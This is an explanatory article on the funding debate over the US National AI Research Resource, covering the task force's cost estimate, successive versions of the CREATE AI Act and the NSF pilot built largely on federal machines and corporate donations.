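# The funding fight over the National AI Research Resource and the CREATE AI Act

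## What the National AI Research Resource is and what it was meant to cost

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is a planned national service that would give researchers, teachers and students in the United States shared access to computing power, data, AI models, software and training. The dispute is mostly about whether the federal government should pay for it, how much it should spend, and whether public computing power would reduce a few large companies' dominance of AI research. Congress ordered a task force, which estimated the cost at about $2.6 billion over six years. As of December 2026, Congress has not passed the CREATE AI Act, which would establish the NAIRR in law. However, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of US academic research, has led a pilot version since January 2024.

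### Why universities ran short of computing power

Compute is the processing power used to train, run and study AI models. Most of it today comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, as it processes a large body of data. The cost grows with the size of the model, the amount of data and the number of times researchers have to start over.

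The NAIRR Task Force, in *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), gathered some published estimates: about $50,000 to train a language model with 110 million parameters, $200,000 for one with 340 million, and $1.6 million for one with 1.5 billion. A professor with a good grant could pay for the smallest of these and probably not for the largest. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, in *Stanford professor Fei-Fei on how a national research cloud would boost AI*, cited an analysis that put its compute at $5 million to $10 million, and wrote that no US university had ready access to computing on that scale. (The figures for the smaller models look high next to that one. They may include repeated runs, which the task force listed among the things that drive cost.)

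University researchers had produced much of the work behind the recent advances in AI. *The Call for a National Research Cloud and the Competition Over Compute*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that some of them feared rising training costs would end that role. Access to data was also a problem, since companies hold the richest collections and few academics can use government records.

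The task force distinguished between capacity, which is room for many people to do work of ordinary size, and capability, which is the means to train a very large model. A service can be good at one and poor at the other, and machine time used for a very large training run is not available to the many graduate students with smaller projects.

### From a Stanford proposal to a federal task force

Li and the philosopher John Etchemendy, who together directed Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), were among the first to ask the government to step in. *Building a National AI Research Resource*, from Stanford RegLab, dates their call to late 2019. They wanted a "National Research Cloud" (a cloud is a set of computers that people use over the internet without owning them). Their March 2020 post for Stanford HAI, *National AI Research Resource*, described a partnership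 between universities, government and industry that would offer academics affordable time on high-end computers, secure access to large government datasets, and expert help with both. Etchemendy told Axios, in *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020), that a researcher at a Kansas college, for example, had no way to do such work.

The leaders of 22 of the country's top 30 computer science universities signed a letter in support, according to Stanford HAI's *How to Build a National AI Research Resource*. The campaign on behalf of the college in Kansas therefore came from universities that were much better off. Li had in mind $1 billion to $10 billion a year, far more than the task force would settle on.

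The National Security Commission on AI, an advisory body created by Congress, came to the idea for a different reason. It wanted to keep the country's technological lead and had concluded, in words the RegLab researchers quote, that "consolidation of the AI industry threatens U.S. technological competitiveness." According to Synced (2020), its chair, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and its vice chair, Bob Work, hoped a research cloud would lower the cost of entry and open AI research to people outside elite universities and big technology companies.

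Some of those companies liked the plan. Amazon's cloud business, Google and Mozilla backed a bill to create a task force, as VentureBeat reported in *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020). Amazon and Google sell cloud computing, and some critics of big technology firms worried that a research cloud would only make such firms stronger. Free-market advocates objected that the government should leave the computing to private companies, which could supply academics with cloud credits. Stanford authors writing in The Hill described and rejected both objections.

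Congress ordered a study of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 but did not create the resource itself. The act, which became law on January 1, 2021 as part of the yearly defense bill, required NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to set up a 12-member task force. Under the U.S. Code (2020), federal agencies, universities and private organizations each got four seats. The law defines the NAIRR as a system that gives researchers and students across scientific fields access to compute, along with AI-ready datasets, teaching tools and user support. Congress did not set a size or price, but it did ask for a plan to sustain the service through both federal funding and partnerships with the private sector.

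The task force began work in June 2021, held 11 public meetings and sent its final report to the President and Congress in January 2023. It found the NAIRR feasible and advisable. Its members included Li; Andrew Moore, who ran Google Cloud's AI business; and Dan Stanzione, who directed the Texas Advanced Computing Center, a university supercomputing site. Several members worked for institutions that could expect to use the NAIRR or to supply it. Such ties are hard to avoid when the law calls for technical experts, but they are relevant when judging the cost estimate.

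### How the task force would have run it

The plan was to offer access to many computers and data collections with different owners through a single website and login, rather than to build one national supercomputer.

A Steering Committee of senior officials from the agencies with a large stake in AI research would set strategy for the National AI Research Resource, approve its budget and choose which resources to include. Its members would be at the level of deputy or assistant secretary, and the director of the National AI Initiative Office, a coordinating office in the White House, would chair it. The task force acknowledged that putting one agency in sole charge would make responsibility clearer, but expected that agency to narrow the service to its own mission. A majority of the task force chose NSF as the "administrative home", where an office of eight to ten federal employees would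 fund the operator and hold it to its contract.

An Operating Entity outside the government would manage the resource day to day. It might be a new organization or a consortium of universities, companies and laboratories. It would build the website, write the rules, train users and review requests for computing time, but it would not run all the hardware. Three boards, on science, technology and ethics, and a committee of users would advise it, and an outside evaluator would check its performance.

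Universities, federally funded laboratories and private companies would compete every two years for awards to supply the NAIRR. The task force wanted at least six awards per round and at least 18 providers once the service reached full size. It capped each award at $200 million, with $90 million for equipment and $110 million to run it for up to six years. Companies could also contribute tools, data, models or computing time in exchange for access to the NAIRR. These contributions were meant to supplement federal money, but the later pilot has depended on them.

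The resource would be open mainly to US-based people at universities and colleges, nonprofits, government agencies and federally funded laboratories, and to startups and small businesses that already held certain federal research grants. Researchers at larger companies could get only limited access, and only for work in the public interest.

Users would receive credits for computing and storage, at rates based on the cost of each. Federal agencies could award credits with their research grants, up to a cap, or researchers could apply directly to the Operating Entity. Small requests, for about $1,000 worth of computing or enough for one class for a semester, would require only a short form, and staff would answer within two weeks. Larger research requests would go to review panels that met every quarter. Users could buy more than their allotment if capacity allowed. The Operating Entity's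 leadership would reserve 5 to 10 percent of all resources for urgent needs, an arrangement modeled on the COVID-19 research effort.

The task force expected the service to open to users about two years after the program started.

### Where the $2.6 billion comes from

The yearly amounts in the task force's budget add up to $2.65 billion, which is usually rounded down, and average about $442 million a year. These figures are in 2022 dollars and are not adjusted for inflation or falling GPU prices.

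| | Year 1 | Each of years 2–6 | Six-year total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing, data and other resources | $375 million | $375 million | $2.25 billion | 85% |
| Operating Entity | $70 million | $60 million | $370 million | 14% |
| Outside evaluation | $5 million | $5 million | $30 million | 1% |
| Total | $450 million | $440 million | $2.65 billion | 100% |

The resources line is based on a replacement schedule in which the government would put $750 million into a new generation of resources every two years, or an average of $375 million a year, and each generation would last six years. The service would reach full size after three rounds, and about a third of it would then be replaced every two years. The $2.6 billion is therefore better read as the first six years of a running cost than as a one-time construction cost. If funding stopped in year seven, the oldest machines would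 begin to retire without replacements.

Of the Operating Entity's normal $60 million a year, $15 million would pay for training and user support, $15 million for its own research and development, and another $15 million for advisory boards, governance and similar items. The website and the work of linking resources would take $10 million, and data curation $5 million. Startup costs add $10 million in the first year. (The task force's own summary gives a range of $55 million to $65 million, which does not quite match its table.)

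The task force based these numbers on one agency's spending on advanced computing between fiscal 2016 and 2021, adjusted because researchers had asked for more time than the machines could supply. Meeting that demand would have cost just over $1 billion for about 19,000 users, or roughly $53 million per 1,000 users. The task force then allowed for rapid growth in the field and added data, software and training. It assumed that every federally funded AI researcher in the groups it had in mind would use the NAIRR to some extent, and that the average user would need about as much computing as a typical user of existing research machines.

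The estimate depends heavily on that last assumption, which bases the NAIRR's cost on what scientists had been using on public machines. That is a sensible way to plan capacity but a poor guide to what keeping up with industry would cost. The capacity targets also suggest a service sized for ordinary scientific use. At full size it would supply 140 million to 180 million hours a year on machines with four GPUs each. The task force calculated that this would give 150,000 people 1,000 hours each, or about six weeks of continuous use of one machine. Alternatively, it could serve 75,000 people and let up to 120 teams a year work on problems at the scale of GPT-3, which was already more than two years old when the report came out. That trade implies about 625,000 hours per team, as much as 625 ordinary users would get.

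At $53 million per 1,000 users, $2.25 billion would cover about 42,000 people, well short of 150,000. The larger figure seems to be based on much lighter use per person, which is plausible if the users include students.

### Why a law creating the NAIRR would not pay for it

Congress normally spends money in two steps, described in James Saturno's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (2023), a Congressional Research Service guide. The first is an authorization, a law that gives an agency the power to do something. It may include a sum "authorized to be appropriated", which House and Senate rules treat as a ceiling, but it provides no money. The second is an appropriation, a law that lets the agency spend, usually for a set period. Congress passes appropriations on a yearly cycle.

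The task force attached a draft bill to its report that would have authorized $440 million for each fiscal year from 2023 to 2028 and given NSF 12 months to establish the NAIRR. The bill itself would have provided no new money. Congress would still have had to fund the NAIRR through its yearly spending bills, where it could have provided the full amount, less, or nothing.

The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act of 2023* (2023) would create the NAIRR along the lines of the task force's plan, but it contains no dollar figure. Congress could still fund the program, because a law that sets up a program carries implied permission to fund it, as Jessica Tollestrup explained in testimony to the Senate Budget Committee. But an authorized sum also serves as a recommendation to the members who write the spending bills, and the bill leaves supporters with no authorized sum to cite.

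Congress also sometimes appropriates money without a current authorization. The practice of authorizing first and appropriating second comes from the rules of each chamber, not from the Constitution, and Congress often departs from it. The Congressional Budget Office tied $461 billion of the appropriations for 2022 to authorizations that had already expired. For AI computing, NSF already had some authority. Another part of the 2020 Act, now in the U.S. Code, directs the agency to ensure adequate access to research infrastructure for AI, and mentions new computing resources and commercial cloud services as ways to do it.

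The same part of the Act authorized about $957 million for NSF's AI research and education in fiscal 2023. NSF received $700 million for AI research that year, according to *CREATE AI Act of 2023*, a summary of the bill from Senator Heinrich's office. The two figures may not cover exactly the same activities, but the shortfall is large. The senator's staff expected the NAIRR to draw on this existing authorization, which rose to roughly $1 billion a year and lists no sums after fiscal 2025. An average year of the task force's plan would have taken 63 percent of NSF's fiscal 2023 funding for AI research.

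## The first bill and a pilot built on donations, 2023 to January 2025

Six months after the task force reported, members of both parties turned its plan into a bill. In July 2023 Senators Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the CREATE AI Act as S. 2714, together with Cory Booker and Mike Rounds. Representative Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, led the identical House bill, H.R. 5077. Neither bill reached a floor vote. While the bills were pending, NSF opened a pilot NAIRR using federal computers and company donations.

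### What the 2023 bills would have set up

The U.S. Senate bill gave NSF one year from enactment to establish the NAIRR and divided control among three bodies. A steering subcommittee of federal agencies, chaired by the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, would approve the operating plan, request the budget and decide how to measure performance. A program office inside NSF would hire an outside operator, review its work every year and replace it if it did badly. The office would have at least three full-time employees; the task force had wanted eight to ten. The operator, which had to be a nongovernmental organization or a consortium, would run the service day to day, much as in the task force's plan.

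Researchers would get a free tier of computing and could buy more at cost. NSF would also have to give "a significant percentage" of each year's computing, a share the bill did not define, to projects mainly about subjects such as privacy, ethics, civil rights or the safety of AI systems. When requests exceeded supply, NSF would have to favor these projects.

The sponsors left funding to the annual spending bills, under NSF's existing authorization of roughly $1 billion a year for AI. In their fact sheet, the Senate sponsors said other agencies could also use their own budgets to contribute supercomputer time or data. Because they relied on the existing authorization, the sponsors did not have to ask colleagues to approve a new one, but the NAIRR would compete with NSF's other AI programs for the same money.

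Anthropic, IBM and Microsoft endorsed the Senate bill, as did several trade associations and the Texas Advanced Computing Center, whose director had sat on the task force. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 5077, the Create AI Act* (2023) lists OpenAI, Google, IBM and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, as endorsers of the House version, along with the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association that had also endorsed the Senate bill. The companies had little reason to object, since the bill put no new rules on their products and required the NAIRR to offer commercial cloud services and access to AI models, which several of them sell.

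The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank in Washington, was more critical in *CREATE AI Act of 2023*. It thought coordination among agencies could cut duplicate spending but warned that such savings are hard to measure. It expected better computers and data to help universities keep researchers whom companies might otherwise hire away. It also approved of giving strategy to the White House office, which is used to working across agencies, and daily oversight to NSF, which is used to managing research grants.

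But the think tank also worried that this division of labor would cause delays. The steering subcommittee, the program office and the operator would all have some say over purchases and over who got computing time, and advisory committees would add more layers. The think tank also objected to diversity requirements, based mainly on the task force's report, which had recommended building diversity into every part of the resource. Its example of a harmful rule was hypothetical. The bill itself asked NSF to improve access for groups historically underrepresented in science and engineering but did not say how.

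Its objection about funding has held up better. Because the money would come from agency budgets, researchers could lose support if one agency had its budget cut, and the agencies with the most money could have the most influence over what research got done. Some members of Congress were already trying to cut nondefense spending.

### The pilot's machines and donors

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI that directed NSF to launch a NAIRR pilot within 90 days. NSF launched it on January 24, 2024, four days ahead of the deadline. Because a president can tell an agency to start a program but cannot appropriate money for it, NSF built the pilot largely from machines that federal agencies already supported and from company donations.

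The pilot was to last two years. NSF's launch announcement, *Democratizing the future of AI R&D*, described it as "a proof of concept to ignite the level of investment needed" for the full NAIRR, so it was partly an effort to persuade Congress. NSF started the pilot with 10 other federal agencies and 25 companies, nonprofits and foundations, and organized it into four parts: open research, research on sensitive data, software that works across different machines, and classroom use.

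Federal machines provided much of the early computing. TACC (2024), the Texas center, announced that its Frontera and Lonestar6 systems were among six national supercomputers in the pilot. The Department of Energy offered time on Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Summit, whose operation it had extended, and access to experimental AI hardware at Argonne National Laboratory. Other agencies contributed data, such as the Department of Agriculture's Census of Agriculture.

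The company pledges varied a great deal in size and in how freely researchers could use them. FedScoop's *National Science Foundation rolls out NAIRR pilot with industry, agency support* gave these details:

| Donor | Pledge | Intended use |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing on its DGX platform | General |
| Microsoft | $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud, plus access to its models | General |
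| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for its models | Research on AI safety, evaluations and effects on society |
| OpenAI | Up to $250,000 in model access or ChatGPT accounts | Historically Black colleges and other minority-serving institutions |
| Anthropic | Access to its Claude model for 10 researchers | Work related to climate change |

Amazon, Google, Meta, IBM, Intel and AMD were also partners, but NSF's announcement gave no dollar value for their contributions. Nvidia spread its pledge over two years, according to NVIDIA's *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot*. These sums may overstate what the donations cost the companies, because a company usually values its own donated cloud credits at about the price it charges customers, which is likely to be more than it spends to provide them.

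Fierce Sensors' *NAIRR pilot gets $30M from Nvidia, $20M from Azure* reported that NSF expected tens of millions of dollars in support from federal agencies over the pilot's two years, and a similar amount from the private sector. If each side gave $50 million, the total would be about a ninth of the $890 million the task force had budgeted for the NAIRR's first two years. The pilot could test the website, the application process and the matching of people to machines, but not the service at anything like its planned size.

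### Who got computing time

The first call for proposals covered government-supported GPU machines and experimental hardware, and closed on March 1, 2024. In a notice to researchers, NSF gave first priority to work on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", a phrase from the executive order's title. Research on health care, the environment, infrastructure and education came second, followed by other AI research.

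Applicants had to describe their project and the computing it needed. Staff checked whether each request fit the call, then matched the successful ones to particular machines, as Nextgov's *NSF launches AI resource pilot to spur US innovation* (2024) described. A researcher could name a machine or leave the choice to the pilot. If the chosen machine was full, staff would try to move a worthy project to another, according to the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

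The pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* told teams to finish within six months, write a three-page final report and make their results public. The pilot did not pay researchers directly, so a professor with no grant still had to find money to pay students and staff. This limits how much free computing can help a poorly funded department.

NSF expected to support 25 to 50 research projects at first, according to Axios' *NSF launches AI research hub* (2024). In May 2024 it announced 35. NSF-funded machines took 27 of them, and Energy Department machines took the other eight. The agency's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, said that reviewers had judged 50 projects worthy but that the pilot lacked the resources for all of them, as FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reported. This suggests that about 15 good projects, or 30 percent,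 missed out in the first round. (The figure leaves out people who never applied and proposals that reviewers turned down, so it is a poor measure of total demand.)

A second call that spring opened the donated resources as well. The University of Rhode Island's *NAIRR Pilot Resource Requests to Advance AI Research* (2024) told its faculty that awards would now last 12 months and requests filed by the 15th of a month would get an answer by the end of that month. The pilot's guidance instead gives the end of the following month. The new call kept AI safety as a priority and added subjects such as cancer treatment, farming, the power grid and advanced manufacturing. Teachers could apply separately for classroom resources.

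By about October 2024 the pilot had made more than 150 awards for research and teaching, according to Bates's article for NSF, *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*. One went to David Baker of the University of Washington, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. His group got 5,000 hours on the Lonestar system in Texas to train AI models of how antibodies and other proteins interact. If NSF counts those hours per server, as the task force did, the award equals about seven months of continuous use of one server, and less than 1 percent of the 625,000 hours that the task force's figures imply for a single project at the scale of GPT-3. An award that size can support good science, but it is too small to train a large language model.

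The donations allowed a University of Michigan team to use Nvidia's cloud, Microsoft's Azure and OpenAI's services together to look for new energy-storage materials. At Southern Oregon University, which has few computers of its own, teachers used a federally supported cloud at Indiana University to introduce undergraduates to machine learning. Their situation was much closer to that of the Kansas college John Etchemendy had described in 2020. Baker's lab, however, was already prestigious, and the count of awards does not show how much computing went to each kind of institution.

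### What NSF asked Congress for

In his fiscal 2025 budget proposal, published in March 2024, President Biden asked for $30 million for the pilot's second year. That was about 7 percent of what the task force had wanted for a normal year of the full NAIRR, and less than the $50 million in services that Nvidia and Microsoft had together pledged.

The money would go through NSF's computing directorate. According to the Computing Research Association's *NSF FY2025 Request* (2024), the directorate's budget would rise by $30 million from fiscal 2023, to $1.07 billion. The pilot alone would have taken an amount equal to that increase.

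NSF was short of money overall. It requested $10.2 billion for fiscal 2025, $1.14 billion more than Congress had provided the year before, according to Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024). Panchanathan told senators that the agency was "essentially just catching up" after cuts. The House Science Committee put the pilot's progress on the agenda of a May 2024 hearing on NSF's budget, according to the hearing charter, *Oversight and Examination of the National Science Foundation's Priorities for 2025* (2024).

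Congress did not provide the increase. After several short-term extensions, it passed a law in March 2025 that held NSF's appropriations for the year at the fiscal 2024 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*. It is unclear how much of that budget reached the pilot. The weakness of paying for the NAIRR out of existing agency budgets was that any new cash for the pilot had to come from other NSF spending.

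### Two committees approve different bills

The Senate Commerce Committee pulled the CREATE AI Act from a meeting in May 2024 and approved it on July 31, along with nine other AI measures. Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, complained that several items on the agenda would move the country toward heavier regulation, in line with Biden's executive order. The law firm DLA Piper's account of the meeting, *Major AI legislation advances in Senate* (2024), does not link his complaint to the CREATE AI Act specifically.

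The senators' rewritten bill, as it appears in the US Congress record, has no steering subcommittee. NSF's program office would approve the operating plan itself and draw up the budget after consulting other agencies. This partly addressed the American Action Forum's complaint about veto points. The new version also no longer reserved a share of computing for safety and ethics projects or gave them priority when machines were full. It let NSF keep the fees it charged users but still contained no dollar figure.

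The House Science Committee took up its version on September 11. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, offered a replacement text that specified funding, the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 5077* (2024). It authorized $430 million for each fiscal year from 2025 through 2030, or $2.58 billion in total, very close to the task force's estimate.

The House text was also more cautious. It dropped the one-year deadline and allowed NSF to establish the full NAIRR only if its director found the pilot "successful" and money was available. The text did not define success, so the decision would have rested largely with the director. It kept the steering subcommittee but limited it mostly to reviewing plans and making recommendations. NSF could still favor safety and ethics projects when computing ran short, but no longer had to. The bill also directed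 NSF to seek more donated resources from industry, universities and nonprofits, so NAIRR would still have relied on donations even with an authorization of $430 million a year.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had helped lead the bill, told the committee that the latest version of ChatGPT had cost more than $100 million to train and that the next generation of models might cost more than $1 billion. He said the bill would "fix that problem" for universities. That is doubtful by his own numbers, since a single $1 billion training run would use up more than two years of the authorized money. Lofgren made the more modest claim that the bill would give NSF the authority to expand the pilot.

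According to the transcript in *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee* (Hendrix, 2024), the committee approved the bill by voice vote after adding technical corrections, and no member objected to the cost. The only argument about money that day was over a different bill, for a center on AI reliability, where Democrats complained that $10 million was too little.

### How the bill died

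By mid-September, Axios considered the bill ready for floor action in both chambers. On September 26, fourteen trade associations, research groups and advocacy organizations wrote to House Speaker Mike Johnson and Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries. They asked the House to pass the bill either alone or as part of a larger bill that Congress had to pass before the end of the year. In the letter, published by SIIA (2024), a software trade association, they cited the bill's 67 cosponsors and competition with China. The signers included TechNet, which represents technology companies, and the Federation of American Scientists.

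The House took no further recorded action. On December 17 Maria Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, reported the Senate version, and it became number 721 on the calendar of bills awaiting the full Senate, according to GovInfo, the government's site for official documents. The Senate took no further recorded action on it before that Congress ended on January 3, 2025, when all unfinished bills expired.

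The best-documented explanation is lack of time. In September, DLA Piper's *AI legislation advances in US House of Representatives* (2024) warned that the committee's AI bills faced an uncertain future because Congress had few working days left around the November election, "not because they are controversial." The firm had made a similar forecast about the Senate bills in August. Both forecasts came months before the bill died, but the timing roughly fits them, since the Senate version reached the calendar only 17 days before the Congress ended.

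There is much less evidence that the bill failed because of its cost. The Senate version authorized no sum, and nobody in the House committee spoke against the $2.58 billion. But a voice vote in a committee that favored the bill is weak evidence of what the whole House would have agreed to spend, and party leaders can let a bill lapse without giving a reason. Neither chamber passed its bill, so they never had to resolve their disagreement over whether the law should include a figure.

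At the start of 2025, no law specifically authorized the pilot. NSF still had general authority to support computing for AI research, but its specific instruction to run the pilot came from Biden's executive order, which Republicans had promised in their platform to repeal.

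## A bill without a price and a pilot made lasting, 2025 to December 2026

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the pilot kept running. An NSF spokesman confirmed this later that year, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*. NSF could continue the pilot under its general authority if it wanted to and had the money. Over the next two years, NSF made the pilot more permanent, while members of Congress worked on bills that specified no dollar amount.

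### The House bill and its donations clause

On March 26, 2025, Jay Obernolte and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, reintroduced the CREATE AI Act in the House as H.R. 2385. Six months earlier the House Science Committee had approved a version that authorized $430 million a year. The U.S. House of Representatives' *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025) authorizes no sum at all. Its funding section is a single sentence, which lets the NAIRR accept "donations of cash, services, and personal property" from the private sector. (Personal property here means movable goods, such as servers.)

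Much of the rest goes back to the 2023 bill, including the steering subcommittee, the outside operator, the one-year deadline and the share of computing reserved for safety and ethics projects. The sponsors dropped the 2024 condition that NSF's director first find the pilot successful.

The 2024 House text also directed NSF to seek donations, but as a supplement to the authorized money. In the 2025 version, donations are the only source of money mentioned in the funding section.

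The sponsors presented the bill's lack of a price as a strength. According to CRA's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025), they said the NAIRR would achieve its impact "without requiring a massive new federal expenditure." They expected partners to contribute cloud computing, datasets, storage, AI models and teaching tools. The argument has some force because companies had already given to the pilot, and a bill with no price is easier to support when an administration is trying to shrink federal agencies.

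The bill permits donations to the NAIRR without ruling out appropriations, and it makes the list of resources the NAIRR must offer "subject to the availability of appropriations." MeriTalk's *House Members Take Another Swing at CREATE AI Act* (2025) overstated this by describing a NAIRR that would run on donations instead of new federal funding.

The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents university computing departments and research laboratories, warned that if Congress appropriated nothing for the NAIRR, NSF would have to take money from its existing budget to run it. Private donations, it argued, were unlikely to make up the difference. Although its members would be among the NAIRR's main users, the CRA questioned whether keeping such a program without federal support would be wise.

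How much NSF would have to divert is less clear. The bill orders the agency to open an office and hire an operator whether or not new money arrives, but the computing depends on appropriations, so NSF could probably satisfy the law with a very small service. NSF could not have funded the task force's version by diverting money. That plan averaged $442 million a year, while the agency's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which handles research computing, made $249 million in awards in fiscal 2025, according to slides from NSF (2026). The office's figure excludes a large supercomputing facility that NSF funds from its construction account. So the bill might take money from other programs, or it might create a NAIRR with an office and very little computing.

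The association's point about donations looks sound. Nvidia's and Microsoft's pledges to the pilot together came to about 6 percent of what the task force had budgeted for the NAIRR's first two years. Companies can also choose what they give and when they stop.

### What NSF asked for and what it got

Just after the association wrote, the Trump administration proposed the largest cut to NSF in the period. It requested $3.9 billion for the agency for fiscal 2026, which the Congressional Research Service calculated as a cut of 56.9 percent. In the same request, NSF said it would continue to support the pilot as a proof of concept for "a potential fully operational NAIRR."

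Congress rejected the cut and provided $8.75 billion, 3 percent less than the year before, according to AAU, an association of research universities. Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reported that the spending package also included $30 million for the NAIRR pilot. The table shows these figures with those for the years before and after. The fiscal 2025 total comes from George Mason University, and the House figure for 2027 comes from *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (2026) by FABBS, a federation of behavioral and brain science societies.

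| Fiscal year | Request for NSF | Congress's response | Money for the NAIRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $10.2 billion | $9.06 billion | $30 million requested for the pilot; amount received unclear |
| 2026 | $3.9 billion | $8.75 billion | $30 million for the pilot |
| 2027 | $3.96 billion, plus $900 million for an Antarctic ship | $7 billion in a House subcommittee's bill | No separate sum in the request's summary of AI spending |

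The $30 million matches Biden's request for fiscal 2025 and is about a third of 1 percent of NSF's budget. It also shows that Congress can fund the NAIRR without passing the CREATE AI Act. This partly answers the CRA, since some money did arrive. But NSF's total budget fell by about $300 million, so the pilot's money came out of a smaller total.

NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) proposed $655 million for all AI work, including research, education, computing infrastructure and test beds. Its summary of that spending does not name the NAIRR. The task force's plan would have taken about two-thirds of that money. On April 30, 2026, a House appropriations subcommittee took up a bill with $7 billion for NSF, well above the administration's request but 20 percent below the 2026 level. The $7 billion figure is preliminary, and the Senate need not accept it.

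### The Senate's slimmer version

The day before the subcommittee met, Senators Young, Heinrich, Rounds and Booker introduced S. 4441. The U.S. Senate's *CREATE AI Act* (2026) is much shorter than the House bill. It would have the NAIRR connect researchers and educators to resources that federal agencies, state governments and nongovernmental organizations provide.

NSF would have one year to establish the NAIRR. A program office inside the Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure would draw up the budget, coordinate contributions and set the rules. The office could hand tasks to one or more outside organizations "as needed," whereas the House bill requires an outside operator. The bill does not create a steering subcommittee of agencies, but an advisory committee would assess how NSF managed the NAIRR.

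The bill allows the program office to acquire new resources and accept in-kind contributions (donated goods or services), but it authorizes no sum for either. The office could charge fees, keep them and spend them without another vote of Congress. Any fee schedule would have to include a free tier, "based on available funds and anticipated costs and demand." The House bill bases the free tier on "appropriated funds," so the Senate wording seems to allow fee income to help pay for it.

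Neither bill sets a minimum for the free tier, so if Congress provided little money, NSF could keep the tier but make it very small. That is a serious gap for professors without grants, whom the NAIRR is supposed to help and who cannot easily pay for more time.

The sponsors gave different reasons for the bill in the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026). Young stressed competition with China, Rounds tied the bill to President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Booker said it would keep a few large companies from being the only ones to shape AI research. Supporters included Indiana University, the trade associations TechNet and the Business Software Alliance, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group. The network's director said the bill would help fund research on preventing loss of control over AI systems.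 It might, but unlike the 2025 House bill, S. 4441 doesn't reserve computing for such research or give it priority.

By June 2026 the Senate bill had not moved past introduction, according to the American Institute of Physics' record *CREATE AI Act of 2026* (2026).

### A unanimous vote in June

The House bill, H.R. 2385, got further, and the House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 on June 25, 2026. Obernolte argued that as training costs rise, "advanced AI research might only be done behind closed doors by large companies," according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee replaced the original text with Obernolte's version and added an amendment from Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, on making NAIRR resources work together.

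The replacement text probably specifies no amount either. The committee said it made "conforming and technical changes," a phrase that would be unlikely to cover adding hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Members did discuss funding that day for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office that tests AI systems. Obernolte's bill on the center would authorize $20 million a year. He called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. The task force's yearly estimate for the NAIRR was 22 times the bill's $20 million.

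The committee was willing to authorize large sums in another bill, H.R. 5351, the NSF AI Education Act, which it approved 33 to 0. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) found that the bill would authorize $1.055 billion a year for NSF from fiscal 2027 through 2031.

H.R. 5351 might matter for the NAIRR because the sponsors of the 2023 CREATE AI Act had expected to use NSF's general AI authorization, which lists no sums after fiscal 2025, and the new bill would authorize a similar amount. But CBO describes the bill as extending NSF's authority over AI education. It lists scholarships, fellowships, research on AI in education, a pilot program for schoolteachers and an outreach campaign as uses, but not the NAIRR. So the bill would renew a large NSF authorization for AI without clearly making any of it available for the NAIRR.

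The 29–0 vote may also make support look broader than it was. LegiScan's *US HB2385* listed 35 sponsors in early September, 26 of them Democrats. The previous House bill had 67 cosponsors by September 2024. Nobody on the committee voted against a NAIRR bill with no price, but that is weak evidence of how many members would vote to spend $430 million a year on it.

### A larger bill with more opponents

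The CRA had predicted that the CREATE AI Act would need to be part of a larger package to pass. Obernolte was already working on one with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from early June, includes a full section on the NAIRR. It keeps the steering subcommittee and the donations clause, and it also doesn't authorize a specific amount of funding.

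The draft would also let in more users. H.R. 2385 admits small businesses only if they have received federal funding, while the draft admits any private company that is less than seven years old and has fewer than 500 employees. That would please startups, but academics could face longer queues if the supply of computing did not grow. The draft still reserves a significant share of computing for safety and security research, but drops that provision's explicit references to privacy, ethics and civil rights.

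The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026). It would put rules on the companies that build the most advanced models as well. Support for shared research computing is broad and fairly quiet, but overriding state laws is a much larger political fight. The package would give the NAIRR a way to reach the floor, but members who liked the research section could still vote against the whole bill.

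### How NSF made the pilot last

The executive branch moved faster. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended building a lean and sustainable operation to run the NAIRR. That gave a program that began under Biden a place in Trump's AI policy. On September 2, NSF invited proposals for an Operations Center to coordinate the NAIRR and run it day to day.

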